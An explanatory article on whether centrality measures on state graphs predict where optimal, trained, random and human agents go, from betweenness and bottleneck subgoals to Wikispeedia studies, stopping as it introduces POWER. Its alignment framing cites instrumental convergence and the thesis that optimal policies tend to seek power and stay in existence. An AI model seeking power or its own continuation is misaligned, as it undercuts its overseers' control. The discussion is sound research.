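# Can the centrality of states predict where optimal and trained agents go?

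## State graphs, centrality measures and what it means to predict visits

Centrality is a score for how important a node is in a network, computed from the links alone. Sociologists devised the first such scores to study small groups of people, and *Centralities in complex networks* (Bovet and Makse, 2021) describes the search for the most important nodes in epidemics, ecosystems and brains. An artificial agent's environment can also be drawn as a network, with a node for every situation the agent can be in and an arrow for every possible move. Centrality scores then rank these situations from central to peripheral. It is less obvious whether agents spend their time in the central ones, especially when nobody knows the agents' goals.

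Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, care about this question because an agent's environment is often easier to know than its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, listed three ways to predict what a highly intelligent agent will do. One can assume that its designers gave it the goal they intended. If it copies a human brain, one can assume that it has kept human motives. Or one can look for steps that would help with almost any goal, such as staying in existence, and expect the agent to take them. Bostrom called this last idea instrumental convergence, and only it works with virtually no knowledge of the goal. If the structure of the state graph could be used to predict where agents tend to go, one could foresee some of their behaviour without knowing their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019),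 in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe a more everyday case, in which a developer knows the environment where a system will run but not the exact form of the reward it will optimize.

Agents may not pursue what would be useful to them, however. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals and the further claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A high centrality score is at most evidence that a state is useful, since many other states are near a central one. How often agents visit the state also depends on the agents, so one has to derive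 or count visits for each kind of agent.

### Environments as graphs

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent is in some state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves the agent to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and gives it a numerical reward. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include any past information that affects what happens next. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

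The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can, with later reward counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write the total from time t onwards as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps cuts the worth of a reward to about a third. An agent with γ near 1 is long-sighted, and one with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total possible. At least one always exists, and quite often several tie.

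The state graph has one node per state and an arrow from s to s′ whenever some action can take the agent from s to s′ in one step. Klissarov and colleagues describe this construction in their overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, a field in which researchers have used betweenness on such graphs to find useful subgoals. The graph deliberately leaves out rewards. It also leaves out transition probabilities, which loses useful information in stochastic environments because a move that succeeds one time in a hundred gets the same arrow as a move that always succeeds.

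A state can include more than the agent's location. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a small grid in which the agent can pick up a key at the top of a hallway and needs it to enter certain areas. The middle of the room with the key and the middle of the room without it are therefore different nodes, with different arrows leading out. The state with the highest empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choices can determine the state that results, was the middle of the room with the key. A graph of locations alone would merge these two nodes, so the modeller's definition of a state shapes the graph on which centrality is computed.

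A very small environment is enough to compare the measures. It has five states in a line, numbered 1 to 5. From each state, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state, and every move succeeds.

### Counting visits, passing and staying

Suppose an agent starts at state 1 of the line, moves to 2, moves on to 3 and then stays there for good. One could say that it visited states 1 and 2 once each and state 3 infinitely often, but infinite counts are awkward to compare. Turner and colleagues, following a standard textbook definition, discount visits in the same way as reward. A visit at step t counts γᵗ, so the discounted visits to a state x are

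f(x) = P(s₀ = x) + γP(s₁ = x) + γ²P(s₂ = x) + …

where P(sₜ = x) is the probability that the agent is in x at step t. At γ = 0.9 the agent's count is 1 for state 1 and 0.9 for state 2. For state 3 it is 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 8.1. The total is 10, and in general it is 1/(1 − γ).

Ji and colleagues multiply these counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, which here gives 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. If the process had a one in ten chance of ending at each step, these would be the probabilities of finding the agent in each state when it ended.

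Discounting visits ties the count directly to the agent's aim. If reward depends only on the state, the value of a policy is the discounted visits to each state, multiplied by that state's reward and summed over all states. The environment alone determines which patterns of visits are possible, and the agent's goal affects only the choice among them. An optimal agent in effect compares all these patterns and picks the one that has the highest value under its goal.

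The discounted count combines two kinds of visit. An agent *passes* a state when it crosses that state on the way elsewhere, and *stays* in a state when it remains there. In the example, the agent passes state 2 and stays in state 3, and at γ = 0.9 the staying weighs nine times as much as the passing. At γ = 0.5 the counts are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so crossing state 2 once weighs as much as remaining in state 3 forever. As γ approaches 1, state 2's share of the count approaches zero. Someone who reports only discounted visits has therefore already decided how much passing matters, perhaps without noticing.

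Turner and colleagues warn against confusing visiting a state with staying in it. They prove that agents which maximize average reward tend not to end up staying in any one given state when there are other states to stay in, but such agents may still pass through it. In their example, the theorem implies that robots tend not to idle at one particular spot in the centre of a room, but it doesn't determine how often they drive across that spot. Visiting and staying are equivalent only at a terminal state, which no action leaves.

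### Four measures of centrality

Alex Bavelas introduced the idea of centrality in 1948, in research on communication. His Group Networks Laboratory at MIT then ran experiments in which small groups solved problems together. According to Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, the early reports all found that centrality was associated with the group's efficiency, its members' satisfaction and whom they saw as the leader. Later findings were mixed, and a reviewer in 1968 complained that the research had produced no consistent and cumulative results. By the 1970s sociologists had so many measures, some of them nearly unintelligible, that Freeman set out to sort them. He found that they were based on three ideas, which he called degree, closeness and betweenness. His scheme does not include eigenvector centrality, which Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, traces to two of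 his own papers from 1972. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, find close relatives of that measure in earlier work on ranking sports teams.

Degree is the number of neighbours a node has. With A(x, y) equal to 1 if a link joins x and y and 0 otherwise,

degree(x) = Σ A(x, y), summed over all other nodes y.

On the line, each end state has one neighbour and every other state has two. The option to stay is technically an arrow from a state to itself, but counting it would add 1 to every state's degree without changing their ranking, so it is simpler to ignore it.

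Closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance to the others, where the distance d(x, y) is the number of steps on a shortest path:

closeness(x) = (n − 1) / Σ d(x, y)

for a graph with n nodes. From state 1 the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 10, so its closeness is 4/10. From the middle they are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the closeness is 4/6. Bavelas's reason for the measure was that a message starting from the closest position would reach everybody in the least time. Some authors, Bovet and Makse among them, leave out the factor n − 1, which changes the numbers and never the ranking within one graph.

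For betweenness, take every pair of other nodes y and z, and ask what fraction of the shortest paths between them runs through x:

betweenness(x) = Σ g(y, z | x) / g(y, z), summed over all pairs y, z.

Here g(y, z) is the number of shortest paths between y and z, and g(y, z | x) is the number of those that contain x. On the line, each pair of states has only one shortest path. The middle state has two states on each side, so it lies between 2 × 2 = 4 pairs and scores 4. State 2 has one state on one side and three on the other, so it scores 3, and the end states score 0. Bovet and Makse count the pairs (y, z) and (z, y) separately, which would double every score. Where several shortest paths exist, Freeman assumed that a message is equally likely to take any of them. The measure therefore includes an assumption about behaviour, which an agent that always breaks ties in the same way would violate.

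Eigenvector centrality has a circular definition: a node's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. In Bonacich's form,

λ · e(x) = Σ A(x, y) e(y), summed over all y,

where e(x) is the score and λ is a constant. The equations have several solutions, and the usual choice is the one with the largest λ. One can find it by repetition. Give every state the score 1, replace each score by the sum of the scores of the state itself and its neighbours, and do it again. After three rounds on the line the scores are 13, 22 and 25 from end to middle, or 0.52, 0.88 and 1 when one scales the middle to 1. They settle at 0.50, 0.87 and 1. (Each state's own score takes part in the sum because the agent can stay. Without that, repetition on a line swings back and forth between two sets of scores, although the solution of the equations is the same.) The measure also has a concrete reading.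 It ranks nodes by how many long walks start from them, where a walk, unlike a shortest path, may double back as often as it likes.

| State | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 (ends) | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0.57 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 1 |

The measures never rank two states on the line in opposite orders, though the middle state and its neighbours have the same degree. The middle has 1.67 times the closeness of an end state and twice its eigenvector score, and its betweenness is 4, compared with 0 for an end. The line is therefore good for testing whether visits follow centrality at all, but less useful for telling which centrality they follow.

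Centrality measures can disagree on larger graphs. They all agree on a star, in which one node touches all the others, and Freeman thought this shared intuition explained why such different measures had the same name. Bovet and Makse give an example where they disagree, a kite-shaped graph of ten nodes drawn by David Krackhardt in 1990. One node has the most neighbours, two others share the highest closeness, and another, on the way to the kite's tail, has the highest betweenness. The claim that agents go to central states is therefore ambiguous on such a graph unless we specify the measure.

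Many environments also contain moves the agent cannot undo, so the direction of the arrows matters. Degree splits into in-degree, the number of arrows coming in, and out-degree, the number going out. Closeness can use the distances *to* a state or the distances *from* it, and betweenness counts directed paths over ordered pairs. Eigenvector centrality has an incoming version, in which a state's score depends on the scores of the states that lead to it, and an outgoing version, in which it depends on the scores of the states it leads to.

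The choice between incoming and outgoing distances can move a state from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Removing the arrow from state 5 to state 4 makes state 5 terminal. Every other state can still reach it, so its incoming closeness stays at 0.40. But state 5 can no longer reach the others, so its distance to each of them is infinite and their incoming closeness drops to 0. State 5 is then the only state with a nonzero score by incoming distances and the only one that scores 0 by outgoing distances, where the other four keep their old values.

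Boldi and Vigna discuss this weakness of closeness. The common fix is to skip unreachable pairs, but this inflates the scores of nodes that only a few others can reach. They prefer harmonic centrality, which adds up the inverses 1/d and takes 1/∞ as 0. On the altered line, the incoming version gives 2.08 to state 5 and 2.5 to the middle, which looks reasonable again. Eigenvector centrality also has problems with one-way graphs. Bovet and Makse note that it may be zero for nodes outside a strongly connected part of the graph (a part in which every node can reach every other), and that it is zero everywhere in a graph without cycles. If no position in a game can ever recur, its graph has no cycles, apart from any moves that leave the position unchanged.

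### What a prediction has to specify

None of these measures is defined in terms of an agent. Predicting visits from a centrality score therefore requires several additional assumptions, and the prediction can fail if any of them is false.

Predicting where optimal agents go requires a distribution over goals, because the best action depends on the goal. Turner and colleagues point out that going left is certain to be optimal if all the reward sits on a state to the left, and never optimal if it all sits on the right. "Random goals" also has at least two natural meanings. The agent may draw a single destination and go there, or every state may receive its own reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. Only in the second case may the agent settle for a fairly good state nearby rather than walk to the best one.

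The starting state also matters. An agent that starts at state 1 has to go through state 2 to get anywhere else, so agents will visit state 2 more often than the middle, despite its lower centrality. It also matters, though less, whether starting in a state counts as visiting it. The agent did not choose its starting state, so Turner and colleagues leave that state's reward out of POWER, their measure of how well an agent can do from a state on average over many goals.

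The discount rate γ can change where an agent goes even when the graph, goal and start are fixed, and centrality scores don't include γ unless someone adds it. Suppose state 2 gives a reward of 0.6 per step, state 5 gives 1 and the other states give none. An agent that starts at state 2 can stay there, or it can go two steps without reward to reach state 5 and stay there. Moving is better when γ² is greater than 0.6, which means γ is above about 0.77. An agent with a higher γ therefore crosses the middle of the line and ends up at its edge, while one with a lower γ never visits the middle.

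Whether a measure predicts visits also depends on the kind of visit. The ends of the line have a betweenness of 0, which is exactly right for predicting where agents pass through, since no agent crosses an end on the way to another state. It would be badly wrong for predicting where agents stay, because any agent whose goal is at an end will stop there. The required accuracy matters too. Ranking the states correctly is a modest standard, and predicting the proportions of visits is much harder. On the line, the four measures cannot all get the proportions right, because each gives different ones.

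Predicting visits also depends on the kind of agent. Optimal agents are the easiest to prove theorems about, but Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. An agent that moves at random has no goal, so the goal distribution is irrelevant and only the probability of each move matters. Agents trained by reinforcement learning fall between these two, and their behavior depends on their training. People who bargain over a network and language models that act through text may have no agreed reward function, so researchers have to observe where they go.

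## Agents sent to random destinations: betweenness

Betweenness counts shortest paths, so it should best predict where agents go when they follow such paths. Suppose a robot starts in a random state and takes a shortest path to another random state, choosing at random if several paths are equally short. On any connected graph with two-way moves, the expected number of times the robot passes through a state on the way is exactly proportional to that state's betweenness.

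The derivation is short. A graph with n states has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of a start y and a destination z, and each pair is equally likely. On the way from y to z, the robot passes x with probability g(y, z | x) / g(y, z), because that is the fraction of the shortest paths that contain x. A shortest path never visits a state twice, so this probability is also the expected number of passes. Averaging over all pairs gives

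expected passes of x per trip = 2 × betweenness(x) / (n(n − 1)).

The factor of 2 is there because betweenness counts each pair of states once, while the robot can travel between them in either direction. The line of five states allows 20 ordered trips, and the robot passes through states 1 to 5 on 0, 6, 8, 6 and 0 of them, respectively. These counts are twice the betweenness scores of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0.

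An optimal agent behaves like this robot when its goal is a single state. Let the destination pay 1 per step and every other state nothing. If the destination is d steps away, the agent can earn at most γᵈ/(1 − γ), and it earns that much only by taking a shortest path. Optimality does not settle how the agent chooses between equally short routes, so the even split remains an extra assumption. (The argument does not cover agents with random rewards on every state.)

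Network engineers use the same identity for data packets. *Nation-State Routing* (2009), a paper on internet censorship and wiretapping, lists the assumptions: every node sends the same amount of traffic, spreads it evenly over the other nodes and splits it equally among the shortest paths. The survey *Traffic flow and efficient routing on scale-free networks* shows that if R new packets enter a network of N nodes at each time step, an average of R × B / (N(N − 1)) packets arrive at a node per step, where B is the node's betweenness with both directions counted. This holds only while every node can forward what it receives. Above a critical value of R, packets pile up. The survey estimates that value by assuming that the jam forms at the node with the highest betweenness.

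Borgatti (2005) argued in *Centrality and network flow* that a centrality formula gives the expected value of some outcome, such as how often traffic reaches a node, for one particular kind of flow, and gives a wrong answer when applied to another kind. Betweenness is the formula for travellers who take shortest paths to random destinations.

Even for these agents, betweenness predicts only which states they pass through, not where they stay. Each state on the line is the destination of 4 of the 20 trips, so an agent is equally likely to end up at any of them. How much this matters depends on what an agent does when it arrives. A *settler* stays at its destination for good, while a *courier* immediately receives a new random destination and sets off again.

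| State | Betweenness | Passes in 20 trips | Arrivals in 20 trips | Courier's share of time | Settler's share of discounted visits (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 (ends) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10% | 17.5% |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 25% | 21.3% |
| 3 (middle) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 30% | 22.5% |

The courier spends three times as long in the middle as at an end. For the settler the ratio is only 1.29, and as γ approaches 1 every state's share approaches 20%. Betweenness ranks the states correctly in both cases. For the courier, it does so on every connected graph with two-way moves, because the visits to a state consist of passes through it and arrivals at it, and the number of arrivals is the same for all states. The settler's visits also depend on how soon it reaches each destination, which has more to do with closeness.

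Visit counts nearly match eigenvector centrality on the line, but not on every graph. If starts, passes and arrivals all count as visits, the line's states get 8, 14, 16, 14 and 8 visits. Divided by the largest count, these are 0.50, 0.88 and 1 from end to middle, and the eigenvector scores are 0.50, 0.87 and 1. They are this close only because both happen to form a similar arch along a line. On a star with four points, the centre gets 2.5 times as many visits as a point, while its eigenvector score is only twice as high.

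### Where the identity breaks

Destinations are rarely all equally likely. If every trip on the line starts and ends among states 1, 2 and 3, the six possible trips pass state 2 twice and state 3 never, although state 3 has the highest betweenness. Dolev, Elovici and Puzis (2010), in *Routing betweenness centrality*, defined a measure that allows for this. As *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of such measures, presents it, the formula is

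visits to x = Σ T(y, z) · δ(x | y, z), summed over all ordered pairs y, z,

where T(y, z) is the number of trips from y to z and δ(x | y, z) is the fraction of them that go through x. Starts and arrivals count as visits. With one trip per pair and evenly split shortest paths, the formula gives ordinary betweenness plus the same constant for every state. It also works for any other routes that contain no loops. But T describes the agents' goals and δ describes their behaviour, so the more accurately one fills them in, the less of the forecast comes from the graph.

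Unequal step costs can also make betweenness useless. Suppose we add a direct move between states 1 and 5, so that the line becomes a ring. Each state now lies on the shortest path between exactly one pair of others, so all five have a betweenness of 1. But if the new move costs as much as five ordinary steps, no optimal agent uses it. The agents still pass the states 0, 6, 8, 6 and 0 times, even though betweenness based on step counts is the same for every state. Computing shortest paths from costs fixes this, but it requires knowing the costs.

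Chance in the transitions sometimes has the same effect as making a move take longer. Suppose that the new move takes no longer than any other but works only one time in ten, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The crossing then takes ten attempts on average, and an agent that minimizes its expected travel time will still walk along the line. Chance that sends the agent off course is harder to deal with. An agent in state 2 on its way to state 4 may slip back to state 1. Agents may then pass through the end states on their way elsewhere, even though those states have a betweenness of 0, and may visit the same state several times on one trip.

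One-way moves make sequences of trips harder to predict from betweenness than single trips. If there is no arrow from state 5 to state 4, the four trips that start at state 5 become impossible. The other 16 trips pass through states 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 a total of 0, 5, 6, 3 and 0 times respectively, which matches the betweenness computed from directed paths. Undirected betweenness would wrongly give states 2 and 4 the same score. But a courier on this graph will eventually be sent to state 5 and never leave. In the long run it spends all its time there, even though state 5 has a betweenness of 0 by either method.

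*Optimal Dynamic Coverage Infrastructure for Large-Scale Fleets of Reconnaissance UAVs* (2016) compares betweenness with traffic flow at 6,716 Israeli road junctions. Its results suggest how much destinations and travel times matter in practice. Plain betweenness, which treats all pairs of junctions alike and measures routes by their number of road segments, explained 20% of the variation in flow. Weighting each pair by the number of trips people make between them raised the figure to 49%, and measuring routes by travel time on empty roads raised it to 61%. Using a mixture of travel times on empty and congested roads raised it to 73%.

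Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the drivers and the roads that is not in the bare graph. Even these figures may overstate how well betweenness predicts real traffic, because the flows came from a traffic model that assigned trips from mobile phone data to roads, not from counts of passing cars. Congestion also limits the flow through the busiest junctions, so although a few junctions had extremely high betweenness, none had correspondingly extreme traffic.

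### Lying between others and receiving visits

Agents without destinations may largely avoid a state that lies between many others. *Betweenness-Central Nodes Under Uncertainty* (Bao, Kontou and Vogiatzis, 2026) illustrates this with a graph of nine nodes. Eight of them form two groups of four, and each node is linked to every other node in its group. The ninth, a bridge node, is the only connection between the groups and has one link to a "gate" node in each. Every shortest path between the groups crosses the bridge, so it has the highest betweenness, 16. Each gate has 15 and the remaining nodes have 0.

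A walker that follows a random link at each step spends time at a node in proportion to its degree. The bridge has 2 of the 28 link ends in the graph, and each gate has 4. The walker is therefore at the bridge only 7% of the time, less than at any other node. A courier on the same graph would be there 24% of the time, more than anywhere else. Only the agent's way of choosing moves differs. Bao and colleagues warn that rankings based on random walks can favour nodes that are often visited over nodes that mediate between others.

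Bao and colleagues study networks whose links fail at random, such as street networks that flood. They imagine an inspection crew stationed at the most central node. In every period, links fail or recover, and the crew moves to the node with the highest betweenness in the part of the network it can still reach. If that part is too small, the process stops. This is an absorbing Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities until it enters one it cannot leave. They score each node by the share of time the crew spends there before the process stops.

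In their worked example, three triangles are attached to a central hub, each by a single link from its gateway node, and the links differ in reliability. Plain betweenness gives the three gateways the same score, while betweenness averaged over many random failures ranks them by the reliability of their links. The crew, however, spends more time at the gateway with the least reliable link than at the gateway with the middling one, because a crew cut off there stays put. This result depends partly on the rule for breaking ties, which happens to select the gateway when a triangle is isolated and all three of its nodes have a betweenness of 0. Still, the crew's visits are not proportional to average betweenness, even though it moves to the node of highest betweenness at every opportunity.

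### Bottleneck states as subgoals

Researchers in reinforcement learning came to betweenness while looking for ways to help agents learn faster. An agent that learns by trial and error can take a very long time to find a distant reward if it chooses one small action at a time. It learns faster with *skills*, ready-made behaviours such as "go to the door" that run for many steps. Building a skill requires a subgoal, and a popular choice is a bottleneck, a state the agent must pass through to reach another region. Doorways are the standard example. Klissarov and colleagues also mention a video game key that opens a door to further levels.

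Early methods looked for bottlenecks among the states an agent visited. McGovern and Barto (2001) searched for states that were common on successful attempts at a task and absent from failed ones. Stolle and Precup (2002) looked for states that an agent visited repeatedly while solving many different tasks. In *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills*, Şimşek and Barto (2007) proposed computing bottlenecks from the state graph instead. For a state v and a starting state s, their score is the sum, over every other state t, of the fraction of shortest paths from s to t that pass through v. Summing these scores over all s gives the betweenness of v.

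In their paper of the following year, *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, Şimşek and Barto use the full measure with a weight for each pair of states:

score(v) = Σ w(s, t) · g(s, t | v) / g(s, t), summed over ordered pairs s, t.

Here g counts shortest paths as before, and w(s, t) reflects how much reward is at stake on the way from s to t. The weights serve the same purpose as the trip counts T in the traffic formula. One can set them from a known reward function or from a probability distribution over reward functions. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary betweenness. Path lengths can include the expected cost of each move.

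A simple cut-off would pick clusters of adjacent states, since neighbours tend to have similar scores, and an agent gains little from ten skills that all lead to the same doorway. Şimşek and Barto therefore chose local maxima, states whose betweenness is at least as high as that of every state one step away. In a grid of two rooms, these were the two squares on either side of the doorway, not the doorway. If each room has m squares, the doorway lies on shortest paths between m² pairs of squares. The square next to it lies on shortest paths between m² − 1 pairs that involve the other room or the doorway, but it also lies on some shortest paths within its own room, which is enough to give it a higher score.

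They tried the method in five environments:

- In Rooms, the agent moves around the two-room grid.
- Shortcut is a grid with one extra long-range move, and the maxima were the two ends of that move.
- In Taxi, a taxi fetches and delivers passengers on a 5 × 5 grid. The highest maxima were at deliveries, and others were at pick-up points and at two squares that restrict movement.
- Playroom contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, a music button and a toy monkey that takes fright if the bell rings while music plays. Betweenness peaked where the agent could change the light, the music or the monkey's mood.
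- In Tic-Tac-Toe, they gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win and 0 to all others. Ten of the maxima were positions from which the agent could set up a fork, a double threat that the opponent cannot block.

Many of the peaks in Taxi and Playroom occur at changes that a map of locations would not show, such as a passenger getting into the taxi.

The agents in the learning tests used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. One agent had only the basic actions, another also had the betweenness skills, and a third had the same number of skills with randomly chosen subgoals. In Rooms, Shortcut and Playroom, each agent faced 100 tasks with random starts and goals. The betweenness skills greatly reduced how many steps the agents needed, and random skills helped much less. The betweenness skills also improved learning in Taxi, and in Tic-Tac-Toe,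 where there was no random-skill agent for comparison. In a four-room grid from the 2007 report, the predecessor of the two-room grid, random skills had already produced a remarkable improvement, so part of the benefit there came simply from having skills that last for many steps.

These experiments support the claim that high-betweenness states are *useful* to agents with varied goals, but they did not test whether betweenness predicts how often agents visit a state. Şimşek and Barto measured how fast agents learned and did not report how often they entered each state. Counting these agents' visits would not settle the question either, because giving an agent a skill for reaching a doorway makes it go there more often.

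Şimşek and Barto do, however, remark that the subgoals Stolle and Precup found by counting visits become more similar to their own as the number of tasks grows. The identity explains this. Stolle and Precup's agent first learns the best route for each of many tasks with different starts and goals. With enough random tasks, the number of times it passes through a state is proportional to that state's betweenness. Counting takes more computation than calculating betweenness directly, because the agent has to solve all those tasks first.

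Computing betweenness requires the complete state graph. Şimşek and Barto sketched an alternative in which the agent builds small graphs from short stretches of its experience and adopts a state as a subgoal if its betweenness is often a local maximum in them. They tested this on a grid without walls, where the penalty for moving from a dark square was a hundred times that for moving from a light one. The agent found the two gaps between the dark areas, which act as doorways although every square is open. Methods that search for thinly connected regions of the graph missed these gaps because the penalties, rather than missing links, created the bottleneck.

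Klissarov and colleagues note that most methods for finding bottlenecks need an explicit graph of separate states and struggle in large or continuous environments. Spectral methods avoid this by training a neural network to approximate certain properties of the graph without building it explicitly. Klissarov and colleagues also note that few studies have shown how targeting bottlenecks helps agents earn more reward or plan faster. But a bottleneck depends on which moves are possible, not on the reward, so a skill for reaching it is often useful across a family of tasks.

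Betweenness is also no longer the best way to choose skills from a graph. In *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Şimşek (2023) divided the state graph into nested clusters and gave the agent skills for moving between neighbouring clusters at each level. They compared these skills with several older methods in six environments, including rooms, an office, a maze and a taxi grid. Agents with the nested skills learned substantially faster than agents with betweenness subgoals in every environment except the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where no set of skills helped much.

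### People finding routes

People looking for a route to a known destination are a useful test case because they have goals but imperfect knowledge of the routes. Bockholt and Zweig, in *Process-driven betweenness centrality measures*, used records of two games. For Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a blocked car, they drew the state graph of one puzzle, with 364 positions, and examined 3,044 solutions by human players. They also examined about 51,000 successful games of Wikispeedia, in which a player starts at one Wikipedia article and must reach another by clicking on links. For both games, they ranked the states by betweenness and by the number of players who visited them, counting starts and destinations in both rankings.

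The two rankings had a correlation of 0.79 for Wikispeedia, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.37 for Rush Hour. Bockholt and Zweig then replaced the uniform destinations with the real ones, which raised the correlation for Wikispeedia to 0.96. The players had used only 0.14% of all possible pairs of articles, and the website had suggested four pairs, such as Brain to Telephone, especially often. The correlation of 0.96 is somewhat inflated, because many articles appear mainly as starts or targets, and the weighted measure includes starts and targets by definition.

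For Rush Hour, the corresponding correction raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.43. All players start from the same position, and the shortest solutions take only three moves. Positions that lie on none of these solutions all have a betweenness of 0 between start and finish, so betweenness cannot rank them. Yet players took five moves on average, and one took 33. Some of the ten most visited positions were not on any shortest solution. Players apparently took some of the same detours, which counting shortest paths cannot predict.

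A larger study of Wikispeedia, *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network* (Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson, November 2026), analysed 70,770 finished and unfinished games on a network of 4,592 articles and 119,881 links. It kept only each player's first game from a given starting article. The games covered around 40,000 combinations of start and target, most of which occurred only once, so the destinations were varied though not uniform.

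For comparison, they simulated four random walkers. Each made walks with the same starting articles and the same lengths as the human games, and they differed only in how they chose the next link:

- The *unbiased* walker chose every link on the page with equal probability.
- The *graph-structure* walker preferred articles with many outgoing links.
- The *semantic* walker preferred articles with common words in their titles, such as "Science" over "Differential Geometry".
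- The *targeted* walker preferred articles whose titles were similar in meaning to the target's title, as judged by a language model.

Bertics and colleagues counted how often the players and each walker visited every article and correlated these counts with five scores. Four come from the graph: degree, closeness, betweenness and PageRank, which approximates how often an endless random walk would visit each article. The fifth is how often the words in the article's title occur in English.

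| Correlation of visits with | People | Unbiased | Graph-structure | Semantic | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Degree | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Betweenness | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Closeness | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Frequency of title words | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

PageRank alone accounts for about 65% of the variation in human visits (the square of 0.81), betweenness for 48% and closeness for 15%. PageRank surprisingly predicts visits better than betweenness, even though the players had destinations and wanted to reach them quickly. This is probably because they could see only the links on the current page, not the shortest paths. Articles with many incoming links appear as options more often. "United States", for example, has 1,551 incoming links and 294 outgoing ones. PageRank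 depends on incoming links, so it partly measures how often players had the chance to click on an article.

People's visits correlated less with all four graph measures than any walker's did, and all sixteen differences were statistically significant. The high correlation between PageRank and the unbiased walker's visits is expected, since both estimate the same thing. It is more informative that people, who have goals and knowledge, fall below that level. Their visits were also more closely related to common title words than those of any walker except the one programmed to prefer such words. Players therefore seem to use familiar concepts as stepping stones, within the limits set by the available links.

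However, none of the walkers in this comparison was a competent navigator. Even the targeted one chose almost uniformly, because the titles on a page tend to be about equally similar to the target. Bertics and colleagues note that programs that always click the most similar title find their way far better. The study also has no agent that takes shortest paths between the same starts and targets, so it cannot show how much of the players' departure from betweenness comes from detours and how much from uneven destinations. Bockholt and Zweig's correlation of 0.96 suggests that a good deal of it comes from uneven destinations.

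Visit counts also leave out the order of the visits. To recover it, Bertics and colleagues took 815 frequently visited articles and followed groups of 15 players for five clicks after they left each one, recording where the group split up. The unbiased walkers split up immediately, with an average of 7.0 branches per split. People averaged 5.5 and stayed together for longer. An article's number of outgoing links explained 71% of the variation in this branching for the unbiased walker but only 24% for people. When the groups were traced backwards to see how players converge on an article, the number of incoming links explained 69% of the variation for the unbiased walker and 36% for people.

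The variation that the links left unexplained was partly systematic. Players left some articles by more varied routes than the links predicted, and left others by less varied ones. They reached "Philosophy" by many routes but left it by similar ones, whereas they both reached and left "United States" by many routes. Bertics and colleagues sorted articles into four types on this basis. When they repeated the sorting on two separate halves of the games, the results agreed on 53% of the articles that could be classified in both, compared with 25% expected by chance. The types derived from random walkers agreed with the human ones no better than chance. Since the players never communicated, they must have come to the game with some shared idea of how to use these articles.

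Part of that common idea is about which single link to click. Bertics and colleagues built a fifth walker that chose each link as often as real players had clicked it, with no memory and no target. It came closer to human behaviour than the other four but did not match it. Outgoing links explained 62% of the variation in branching for the unbiased walker, 39% for the click-copying walker and 31% for people. The remaining difference must come from players considering where they have been or where they are going.

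This fits an older conjecture by Robert West and Jure Leskovec, who suggested that players first move to a broad article with many links and only then narrow their search. Such a player passes a hub early and then stays among more specific articles, while a random walker keeps returning to the hubs. Games that passed through articles from which players' next moves were unusually widely scattered had starts and targets that were slightly further apart in meaning.

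## Optimal agents with random rewards: the number of places to stay

Unlike a traveller with a fixed destination, an agent with random rewards has to decide where to stop as well as how to get there. Turner and colleagues developed a theory of where such agents go. In its simplest form, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, for example uniform between 0 and 1. Together, these rewards make up a reward function. The agent knows its reward function and acts optimally, while the person predicting its behaviour knows only the distribution.

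For long-sighted agents, the prediction depends mainly on how many states the agent can remain in and where those states are. None of the four centrality measures counts such states.

### Optimality probability and POWER

The *optimality probability* of an action is the share of reward functions for which that action is optimal. One of Turner and colleagues' examples is small enough that we can calculate this probability by hand. The agent has two possible moves. One leads to a terminal state A. The other leads to a state B, where the agent cannot stay and must move to one of two terminal states, C or D.

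Let a, b, c and d be the rewards of these states. The agent can collect a at every step, or b once and then the better of c and d forever. Averaged over the discounted steps, it compares

a with (1 − γ)b + γ · max(c, d).

With uniform rewards, b averages 1/2 and the better of two draws averages 2/3. The chance that a uniform draw falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number, so the move to B is optimal with probability (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6. This probability is near 1/2 when γ is near 0, because the agent then looks almost only at the next state, and rises toward 2/3 as γ approaches 1, because two of the three terminal states are reached through B.

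The formula for POWER makes precise how well an agent can do from a state on average:

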